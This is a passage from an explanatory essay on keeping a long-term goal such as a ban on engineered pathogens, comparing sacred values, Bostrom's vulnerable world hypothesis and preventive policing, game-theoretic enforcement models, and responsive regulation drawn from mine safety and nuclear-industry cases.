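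The 30 percent weight also fits badly with the idea of a sacred goal. People who hold a value sacred refuse to trade it for ordinary benefits, but Hanson's measure trades the two at a fixed rate. In the example above, 10 points of progress towards living in space were worth 4 points of everything else but not 5. Calculations of this kind outraged Tetlock's participants. Hanson could reply that citizens need to treat the goal as sacred only when they vote on the measure, and that the markets would then handle the trade-offs where citizens don't see them. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic, which partly supports this reply. But people who get used to trading their sacred goal may stop regarding it as sacred, and then they would have no reason to sacrifice for it proudly.

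Another difficulty, suggested by Harwick's work, is that citizens may find it hard to revere the space goal if they know that planners chose it for its side effects. Harwick discusses medieval trial by ordeal, in which the accused put his hand in boiling water and believers expected God to protect the innocent. The economist Peter Leeson argues that this worked because innocent believers agreed to the ordeal and guilty ones refused, so priests could make the ordeal milder for anyone who agreed. If the guilty had understood this, they would have agreed too, and the court could not have used the ordeal to tell them from the innocent.

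Governments do try to create sacred values, however. Sloman reports that Iran's leaders campaigned to persuade Iranians to treat having nuclear weapons as a sacred value, derived from the country's right to autonomy. If campaigns like this succeed, Hanson's plan becomes more plausible, but they could just as easily lead a society to revere a dangerous technology as a ban on it.

### When loyalty and the goal come apart

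The commune studies measure how long groups lasted, and Bader and colleagues warn against treating that as success. A commune may survive for a century by abandoning its founding purpose. The sacrifices may also bind people to each other more than to the goal. A biologist who has given up a great deal for her institute might then follow it into a weapons programme.

Durkheim's account suggests that a group defined by a shared goal can't abandon that goal and remain the same group. The goal can hardly outlast everyone who cares about it. This argument is strong for goals central to a group's identity, such as pacifism for Quakers. It is weaker for a pathogen ban, because most biologists would still think of themselves as biologists without it.

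Sacred values also make compromise harder. Sloman thinks people like them partly because they don't have to weigh one thing against another, which is often the hardest part of a decision. He describes a study by the political scientist Morgan Marietta in which students read either absolutist arguments about issues such as gun ownership or arguments about consequences. The absolutist arguments didn't change the students' opinions, but they made the students more likely to say that the issue was too important for normal democratic politics. Sloman also reports that when the anthropologist Scott Atran studied offers of money to Palestinians and Jews to cooperate with the other side, he found that the offers made them more disgusted and more willing to use violence.

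This resistance to bribery is an advantage for a pathogen ban. But if biologists shun anyone who questions the ban, they may never learn that it is blocking a useful vaccine, and a mistake in the goal could become very hard to correct.

Atran's work suggests that people can compromise without giving up what they hold sacred. People became more willing to consider the other side's demands when that side made a symbolic concession, such as an apology that recognised their sacred values. Tetlock's hospital experiment suggests another way to revise a rule. A biologist who wants an exception for vaccine research could present it as a choice between some lives and others, and her colleagues might then respect her for thinking hard about it.

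People who want to break the rule can use the same argument. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that taboos against particular weapons can stop restraining individuals when they conflict with other norms. One of his cases is General George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff in the Second World War, who proposed using chemical weapons. A general who believes that gas would save his own soldiers is weighing one duty against another, not trading a sacred value for money, so he may break the taboo with a clear conscience. Even a commitment that no bribe could shift may therefore fail when a government is losing a war.

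War also shows how loyalty within groups can turn them against each other. Sloman observes that communities define themselves partly by who they are not, which easily becomes hostility. Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki (2023) note in *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* that shirking is so dangerous in a conflict that a group needs to know which members it can rely on. Members can show their reliability by making costly sacrifices. Practices that build trust within a group may therefore also make it a more formidable enemy, and two close-knit rival nations might each regard their own pathogen research as a sacred duty of defence.

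Shared sacred values don't always have this effect. Pasek and colleagues reported in 2023 that thinking about their god made people more cooperative with members of other religions. Groups can also form across borders. Biologists in rival countries read the same journals and sometimes train in the same laboratories, so a professional taboo could restrain people whose governments are enemies. It would have the least effect on those who work in secret, because a military biologist's friends, reputation and patriotism may all tie her to the weapons programme. She and her colleagues there can be as devoted to one another as members of a commune.

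## The case for institutional enforcement

The biologists in that weapons programme believe in their cause and trust one another, and both make them more likely to break the ban. Advocates of enforcement conclude that an outside body must be able to stop them. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for this view in *Leviathan* (1651): "covenants, without the sword, are but words." He thought that people's natural passions lead them to partiality, pride and revenge, so they keep agreements reliably only when they fear a power that can punish them.

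In Hobbes's account, even people who want to keep the rules can't safely do so without a power strong enough to protect them, and each person may then rely on his own strength. Conditional cooperators face a similar problem. A country might be willing to close its pathogen laboratories but keep them open because it can't tell what its rival will do. Enforcement would let it close them without fear that the rival will exploit it.

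Hobbes also thought that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with the help of allies. A plotter who might have killed a king in Hobbes's time might kill millions of strangers with an engineered pathogen.

Governments keep many treaties without any world police, which counts against a literal reading of Hobbes. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would reply that most of those treaties require little of governments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a narrower argument, about technologies so dangerous that even rare breaches would be disastrous.

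### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can go back in the urn, because a technology can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than by care.

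Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imaginary history, the physicist Leo Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. To persuade many colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, and that would spread the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the physicists who lost their jobs would work out the reason. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities.

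Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade.

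The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world is now. States can't police their territory well enough to stop nearly every individual or small group that attempts a crime, even one that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

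He describes four types of vulnerability. In type 1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. Easy nuclear weapons are one example, and an engineered pathogen could be another. If five semi-skilled people could make such a pathogen in a year, and a single release could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. In type 2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction. If each of two nuclear rivals could wipe out the other's weapons by striking first, each might attack out of fear of the other. In type 2b, a great many people have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to a catastrophe. Global warming would be like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

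Type 0 is an accident, in which responsible people go ahead with a technology because they missed a hidden risk. American scientists made a smaller mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15. Enforcement can do little about type 0, because even a well-coordinated world would have gone ahead.

### Where persuasion and deterrence run out

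A member of the apocalyptic residual may want destruction more than she fears any penalty. Bostrom therefore thinks deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every culprit afterwards. The police would have to stop her before she completed the attack.

Persuasion has a similar limitation. Bostrom estimates that a campaign against extremism that halved the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be. If it let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, it might be about equally likely to let her kill a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. These possibilities span about four powers of ten, and so does the number of willing people needed to devastate civilisation. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the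 number needed lies between the new total and the old one. Those totals differ by a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance is roughly 0.3 / 4, or 7.5 percent.

Type 2b is no easier. Suppose half the world's population would do something harmful to save 1 percent of their income, and that this would devastate civilisation. If people became so much more altruistic that it took a 2 percent saving to tempt them, they would avoid disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

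Bostrom is more hopeful about persuasion in type 2a cases, where only a handful of governments may be able to do the damage. If two nuclear rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do, an advantage in striking first would be much less alarming. He also thinks screening staff could help in the early years of a dangerous technique, when only specialists in certain laboratories can use it. His case against persuasion is therefore much weaker for harms that only a few governments can cause than for those that millions of people can, where it is strong.

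### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom thinks states would need preventive policing to survive a type 1 vulnerability. They would have to be able to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. His extreme example is the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He says he chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use it.

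Surveillance inside each country wouldn't restrain governments. It might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. For a type 2a vulnerability, Bostrom thinks the world would need a body able to prohibit all states from using the technology destructively. That body might order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and then inspect them as intrusively as necessary. A pathogen that one person could use to kill billions would require both global governance and preventive policing. If even one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, a killer could operate there.

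Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a clear danger before building these institutions. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to set up, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new scientific result within a week of its publication. International agreement can take even longer. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

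Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that it gives the world a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons on the other side. This reason supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, which is well short of a world police state. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff, better tracking of equipment, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

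Some of what he allows is still hard to accept. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency.

### Objections and replies

Bostrom himself warns that a government could turn the cameras on its opponents. He adds that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Even if a careful government built a surveillance system and left it switched off, a worse government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

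He replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use of the system, and could show officials only the information they need. He admits that nobody knows how well this would work in practice. He also suggests that starting a project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a crisis, and he thinks that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting to avoid devastation. This last reply depends on which disaster is worse, and civilisation could perhaps recover more easily from the death of 15 percent of its people than from a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

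The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, worries that repression produces the people surveillance is supposed to catch. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism similarly radicalises a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, and that limiting totalitarianism would therefore make civilisation safer.

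A novel is weak evidence about how real people become terrorists. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that if halving the residual lowers the risk only slightly, doubling it should raise the risk only slightly, and good interception could more than compensate. But interception would not compensate if the police created far more enemies than they caught.

Ćirković also objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when engineers develop each technology step by step from established ones. He suggests that researchers could therefore map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. Bostrom accepts part of this, since he wants to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. But he warns that risk assessment can itself create risks by producing information that helps people do harm, and such a map would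 be very useful to the apocalyptic residual. The map would also still need enforcement, because someone would have to keep people away from the dangerous branches. Ćirković presents both of his ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies rather than criticisms of them.

Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In a blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see anyone produce a data series in which small groups become able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that people who plan for extreme but very unlikely outcomes will make bad policy. Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is already vulnerable, and a black ball could be a sudden discovery with no trend leading up to it. Still, his objection is a good reason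 to hesitate over universal monitoring, which would be a burden every year whether or not a black ball exists. It is a weaker objection to background checks in a few laboratories.

### When one breach is enough

Type 1 vulnerabilities involve huge numbers of people, but far fewer people can make a rule fail if a single breach is catastrophic. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made an early version of this point, which is quoted in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he told the House of Lords in 1945 that it was "not enough to make war rare". He thought the world had to abolish great wars altogether.

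Suppose ten governments are able to make a catastrophic pathogen, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking the ban on it. The chance that all ten keep the ban for twenty years is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent, because the ban has to survive ten governments' decisions in each of twenty years. If each government's yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. Halving the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent would raise the chance to only 13 percent. And even a risk of 0.1 percent is too high for a goal that has to last a century, since the chance of a hundred years without a breach is only 37 percent.

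This calculation assumes that governments break the ban independently. They might instead all keep it in ordinary years and all break it in a world war. If such a war has a 2 percent chance of starting each year, every government still has a 2 percent yearly risk of breaking the ban, but the chance of twenty years without a breach is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. Breaches that happen together are less dangerous here because ten do no more harm than one. Links between governments can also raise each government's yearly risk, for example if each starts a weapons programme because it suspects the others.

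The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which makes a breach certain eventually, however small the risk. If the risk instead started at 2 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the chance of twenty safe years would be 17 percent, and the chance of the ban lasting forever would still be about 13 percent. The risk could also rise, if people forget why the ban exists or the technology becomes cheap enough for more groups to use.

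Finally, a breach may not be irreversible. If doctors could contain 95 percent of releases, a 2 percent risk of a breach would mean only a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and the chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be back at 82 percent. Intercepting 95 percent of attempted breaches, or persuading 95 percent of would-be violators not to try, would have the same effect. The arithmetic shows how reliable a society has to be, but not whether force is the best way to become that reliable. An advocate of enforcement also has to argue, as Bostrom does, that persuasion can't achieve it, which is easier to believe of a million individuals than of ten governments.

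Even people who fully share a goal may need a binding rule. Bostrom points out that when many people can each take a step, someone will probably take it even if it is very unwise, because people's judgements differ. He and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten scientists all want to prevent pandemics, and each has to decide whether publishing a certain result would help vaccine makers more than terrorists. If publishing would help terrorists more, and each scientist has an independent 10 percent chance of getting this wrong, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Making them care more about preventing pandemics wouldn't lower that chance. A binding majority vote would lower it to about 1 in 7,000.

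### Who makes the enforcers enforce?

An inspector who discovers a breach may prefer to ignore it, because confronting a powerful laboratory takes effort and could be dangerous. Harwick argued that selfish people can't escape this problem just by hiring more police. But in *Sustaining Cooperation*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2020) show that a group of entirely selfish people can, in theory, solve it.

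In the simplest version of the model, a group consists of several producers and one enforcer. In each period, every producer chooses how much effort to put into cooperating. Her effort is a burden to her but benefits everyone else, including the enforcer. He sees what each producer has done and can then punish any of them, but punishing takes effort too. If the group met only once, no producer would contribute and the enforcer would not punish anyone.

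Because the group meets again and again, people can make their future behaviour depend on what others do now. A group without an enforcer can threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone shirks. A group with an enforcer can do something less drastic. He punishes the shirker once, and in the next period everyone goes back to cooperating. Only if he fails to punish her do the producers lose trust in him and stop cooperating permanently. This arrangement holds together when

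producer's cost of cooperating ≤ harm from the punishment

enforcer's cost of punishing ≤ d / (1 − d) × his benefit from cooperation per period

where d is again how much a person values the next period compared with this one. Suppose d is 0.9 and cooperation gives the enforcer 10 units per period. Future cooperation is then worth 0.9 / 0.1 × 10 = 90 to him, so he will carry out a punishment that costs him anything up to 90 rather than let cooperation collapse.

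If the public also punished the shirker, say by withdrawing all cooperation for three periods after each breach, the enforcer would stop punishing. He would lose 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24, from the withdrawal even though he had done his job. Continued cooperation would then be worth only about 66 to him, less than the 80 he would lose by carrying out the punishment.

If enforcement is effective, this loss outweighs the extra pressure on the shirker. Suppose each unit of the enforcer's effort inflicts two units of harm. On his own, he can threaten her with 180 units. If the public withdraws cooperation for three periods, he can threaten her with only about 131, and the withdrawal itself harms her by at most another 24, for a total of about 156. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that if a unit of effort inflicts at least one unit of harm, cooperation is highest when only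 enforcers punish a breach, and punish it only once. Punishing a shirker repeatedly for the same breach would give her less reason to resume work, and the enforcer also benefits from her work.

When enforcement is less effective, the group may do better with a mixture. The enforcer still punishes the shirker, who must then make amends by contributing for a period while the other producers hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that modern societies rely more on specialised enforcers partly because investigating and catching offenders now takes fewer resources. They also cite the economic historian Avner Greif's comparison of two groups of medieval traders. The Maghribi traders enforced agreements among themselves, while their Genoese rivals used public institutions, which proved more efficient as trade expanded.

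Enforcers also make a group less vulnerable to accidents. Where people rely on completely withdrawing cooperation as punishment, one mistake can cause cooperation to collapse. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention accounts of societies with weak states, such as Somalia, where small offences start major feuds. With enforcers, cooperation collapses only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to respond. If each failure independently has a 1 percent chance of happening in any period, the chance of a collapse in that period falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

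These results are clearest when everyone can see everything that has happened. When people can see less, Acemoglu and Wolitzky need extra conditions to prove that a single punishment is best, for example that enforcers know more than producers. They also construct a case in which a "three strikes" rule does better, though it raises the level of cooperation only from 493.827 to 493.830.

A real government has many layers of enforcers. In an extension of the model, supervisors punish officers who neglect their duty, and more senior officials punish the supervisors. Nobody supervises the top officials, so only the threat that the public will stop cooperating deters them from neglecting their own duty. Enforcement in the model therefore depends on public trust, and the threat works only if people would really withdraw that trust. But once cooperation had collapsed, everyone would gain by agreeing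 to resume it, so an enforcer who expected this would have less to fear from neglecting his duty.

The model also fits an engineered pathogen imperfectly, because it relies on punishing a breach afterward. If the breach has killed most of the population, there may be nobody left to punish it, and any survivors may have little future cooperation to gain by doing so. Penalties would have to apply to earlier steps, such as refusing an inspection or buying forbidden equipment.

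The model largely leaves out abuse of force, and the enforcer's main temptation in it is to do too little. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would also stop him from robbing the public, as long as people could observe robbery as easily as a failure to punish. But officials can often misuse surveillance recordings in secret. The threat also works only on enforcers who need the public's cooperation. Bostrom imagines a ruler whose AI police can suppress any resistance and whose robots do the work. Public cooperation would be worth far less than 90 to such a ruler, who could still punish people as harshly as before. AI might even make such enforcement permanent.

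## The case for persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

Ordinary regulators depend on the public's cooperation, though a ruler with robots and AI police might not. Australia had one workplace safety inspector for every 5,616 workers in 1984, according to a survey for the Australian Institute of Criminology, so regulators had to rely on most employers to follow most rules unchecked. Some writers conclude that a government should begin with persuasion and keep penalties ready for people who don't respond. They think that using force too early spoils the goodwill of people who would have complied anyway, and that persuasion without the threat of penalties encourages others to take advantage.

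The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known version of this approach, which they call responsive regulation. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls it arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement in recent years.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Applied to a laboratory that stores dangerous samples carelessly, their example has six levels:

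1. An inspector explains the problem and advises the laboratory on how to fix it.
2. If nothing changes, the regulator sends a warning letter.
3. It then imposes a civil fine.
4. It prosecutes the laboratory for a crime.
5. It suspends the laboratory's licence.
6. It revokes the licence for good.

The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most cases should end there. The regulator moves up a level only when the laboratory fails to respond, and gives it fair warning and time to comply before each step. Once the laboratory reforms, the regulator moves back down and treats it as law-abiding again, because the laboratory would gain nothing by reforming if the regulator stayed harsh.

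This rule is a form of tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist John Scholz had argued that it suits regulators and firms because they meet repeatedly.

Braithwaite reached the same rule from a different view of motives. In his fieldwork on nursing homes, he met managers who spent a lot to comply even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. He also met managers who cared mainly about money, and many who cared about both money and compliance and behaved differently from one month to the next. An inspector can't reliably tell in advance which sort she is facing. If she starts with advice, she avoids insulting the willing managers and finds out who the others are when they ignore her. Some regulators he interviewed described another sort, owners who let the state close their nursing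 homes rather than take orders. Fines would not have changed these owners' behaviour, but taking away a licence works because it removes their ability to do harm, whatever they want.

Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, companies regulate themselves. One level up, each company writes its own rules, and the government approves them and punishes breaches. Above that, the government writes the rules and inspectors decide when to punish. At the top, inspectors must punish every breach. Companies that want to stay near the bottom have a reason to discipline any company that cheats.

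### How a penalty in reserve works

Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the more severe the penalty at the top of the pyramid, the more cases a regulator can settle by persuasion at the bottom. But a severe penalty isn't enough on its own if officials will rarely use it. In the earlier example, the threat of punishment had to be worth at least 50 to stop the laboratory director, and inspectors had a 0.4 chance of catching her. Suppose the only penalty is closing her laboratory, which would cost her 5,000, and officials find this so drastic that they would do it in only one of every hundred cases they discover. The threat is then worth 0.4 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 20, so she goes ahead.

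If the regulator also fines her 160 in nine cases out of ten, her expected fine is 0.4 × 0.9 × 160 = 57.6, which is enough to stop her. A richer director might breach the rules anyway and pay the fine. But if officials would close the laboratory of one in five directors who repeat a breach after a fine, her next breach carries an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 400. Fining first makes the threat of closure believable, because officials can defend closing a laboratory once they have tried everything milder.

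Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to keep these threats in the background. They imagine a boss who gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee knows that the boss could fire her for pocketing the money, but she feels trusted until the boss mentions it. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite found that in American and Australian nursing homes, at least one staff member gave the inspection team a useful tip during almost every inspection. Persuasion can therefore help regulators detect violations as well as lead people to value the goal more.

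There is little evidence for the larger prediction. Among 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and his colleagues called one group "benign big guns". These agencies had great powers but almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could shut down stations. But Braithwaite says in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that the data can't show how effective each agency was. A regulator may leave its largest penalty unused because everyone complies, or because it fears the industry.

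### The coal mines behind the idea

The pyramid comes from Braithwaite's 1985 book on coal-mine safety, *To Punish or Persuade*. He studied 39 mine disasters and concluded that companies breaking the law had caused them, not miners' mistakes or unstoppable forces of nature. He also visited American coal companies with outstanding safety records and found that their safety staff had real authority and the backing of senior managers. Inspectors could hardly create that by prosecuting every fault, and he argued that if they tried, they would spend more time in court than in mines. He recommended mixing education with a wide range of penalties against both companies and individual managers.

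The disasters show that breaking safety rules can kill people, and that good advice alone had not stopped these companies from breaking them. They are weaker evidence for the pyramid itself. Many mines break the rules in any year without a disaster, so an investigator would expect to find some breaches at any mine where a disaster happened. Braithwaite also did not compare mines whose inspectors escalated step by step with similar mines whose inspectors took a different approach.

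*Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspectors acting under the American mine-safety law of 1969 reduced rates of death and injury, but that the fines had a negligible effect. This fits Braithwaite's view that the contact between inspector and mine matters more than routine fines. But it doesn't show that inspectors could have succeeded without coercive powers, because the same law let them order miners out of a dangerous area immediately, and an idle mine loses money quickly.

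### Paying because others have to

Penalties may also encourage compliance from people who were never going to be penalised. In her 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*, the political scientist Margaret Levi asked why people pay taxes they could often evade. She called their behaviour quasi-voluntary compliance, voluntary because they choose to pay and "quasi" because the state will punish those it catches not paying. In her account, taxpayers are willing to pay as long as they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and other people to pay their share. Without penalties, honest taxpayers would come to feel like fools. Levi thought something like this happened in Australia in the 1970s, when wealthy people openly used artificial schemes to avoid income tax and others became less willing to pay.

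Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, judged that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey, but only if the 5 percent faced a believable threat. These figures were impressions rather than measurements, but they resemble what experimenters later found about conditional cooperators. If he was right, punishing the 5 percent mainly serves to keep the 75 percent willing to obey.

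Ostrom found a similar combination in communities that had managed a shared forest, fishery or irrigation system for generations. She summarised their common features in eight design principles. The community knows who belongs. Its rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more do more of the work. Most people affected by the rules can help change them. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, the government accepts the community's right to organise, and large systems are made up of smaller ones.

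In some Japanese villages that Ostrom described in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, a guard who caught someone cutting wood out of season would usually demand a little money and some saké. A villager who kept offending could lose the right to use the common land and, eventually, his place in the village. The small penalty showed the offender that someone had noticed and his neighbours that he wasn't getting away with it.

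A study of 48 Indian irrigation systems that Ostrom cites supports the same conclusion. Farmers maintained canals less well where they thought a local elite had made the rules, and villages reported frequent rule-breaking where a government agency allocated the water. Who made the rules may not explain these differences, since villagers who already get on well may find it easier both to write rules together and to repair canals. Irrigation rules also have advantages over a pathogen ban, because farmers can see when a neighbour's field is wet and the system can survive a night of stolen water.

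### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear power is a harder test, because the technology is dangerous and the operators are large companies. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the companies that ran the country's other reactors realised that another bad accident at any plant might end the industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, published in 1994 by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is about INPO.

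INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies who watch people work and can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare at a meeting with their peers, so an executive with a poor grade loses standing. His company may also pay more for insurance, since the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account. Under federal law, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute.

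INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine a company or shut down its reactors. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why this mattered. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then told the company that its senior management was at fault, and its top executives soon left. Peer pressure had failed on its own, but once the reactors were idle, INPO could press for changes that went well beyond stopping operators from sleeping on duty.

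Safety did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's protection system detects a problem, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC introduced many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators were gaining experience, and companies wanted to avoid losing revenue from idle reactors. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare them with. Rees's history makes it plausible that INPO contributed, but it can't separate INPO's effect from these other causes.

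The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of a hundred reactors had a 1 in 4,000 chance of melting down each year, the chance of no meltdown in forty years (4,000 reactor-years) would still be about 37 percent.

Conditions also favoured INPO. Its members were a few dozen companies that the government already licensed, with plants too big to hide. They sold electricity mostly in separate territories, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. Biologists might likewise fear that one leak would bring a public backlash against every laboratory, which would give them a reason to inspect one another, but their inspections would cover only the laboratories that had joined the scheme.

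### Results in practice

On his website, Braithwaite lists research that he regards as evidence that responsive regulation works, including a 2016 review by the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of studies on deterring corporate crime. They found the most promising results where regulators combined several approaches, and less convincing results for punishment alone. This supports mixing persuasion and penalties, but it only indirectly supports starting with persuasion, because a regulator could mix them in any order.

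Inspectors also find the pyramid hard to use. In a 2009 study of Dutch food inspectors, Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk found that inspectors disagreed about how strict to be in the same situation, and that businesses often felt coerced when an inspector meant to persuade them. A firm that can't tell which level of the pyramid it is on can't learn much from moving up or down.

Some regulators lack the upper levels. The survey for the Australian Institute of Criminology describes a construction inspectorate in Victoria that made 2,300 inspections in 1983 and never prosecuted anyone over the life-threatening practices it found. Parliament had passed a construction safety law in 1979, but the government had still not brought it into force. A Queensland inspectorate with 121 staff, by contrast, began 7,003 prosecutions between 1976 and 1984, but 684 of the 1,195 in one year were against factories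 and shops that had failed to renew their registration.

Politics can also remove an existing penalty. Ayres and Braithwaite report that enforcement under America's Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of its 1977 peak by 1982, early in Ronald Reagan's presidency. After a public backlash, it rose to 30 percent above that peak by 1984. A polluter who expected such a swing might sensibly wait for a friendlier government. A penalty held in reserve for a century-long goal would have to survive about 25 presidential elections.

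### Regulators who side with the industry

Regular, friendly contact makes persuasion possible, but it also gives a company time to win the regulator over. In 1979 a methane explosion killed 14 workers at the Appin coal mine in New South Wales. Investigators found many breaches of the safety rules, but the state prosecuted no company officials. Inspectors had gradually adopted the company's point of view. Yet managers were willing to have workers prosecuted for offences such as riding on the conveyor belts.

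Something similar happened in the nuclear industry despite oversight by both INPO and the NRC. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. NRC staff had suspected cracks in that part of the reactor and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had done so in large part to spare the company expense.

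Ayres and Braithwaite recognise the danger that a company will win over its regulator. An agency could guard against this by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but inspectors and companies would then find it harder to build trust. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer to bring in a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, that would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and be able to prosecute if the regulator would not. The company would then have to win over both the regulator and the third party.

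Australian mining offers some support. *Ten steps from disaster*, published by the international trade-union federation ITUC, reports researcher Michael Quinlan's finding that safety systems were safer when workers had an active role in them. The two main mining states introduced full-time union safety officers in the late 1990s and had no mine disasters in the years that followed, although the industry grew substantially. Disasters are rare enough that this could be partly luck, and unions have an interest in the conclusion. In pathogen research, a third party would also need to see information that could help someone build a weapon, so governments would probably allow very few to take part.

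### Escalating before the disaster

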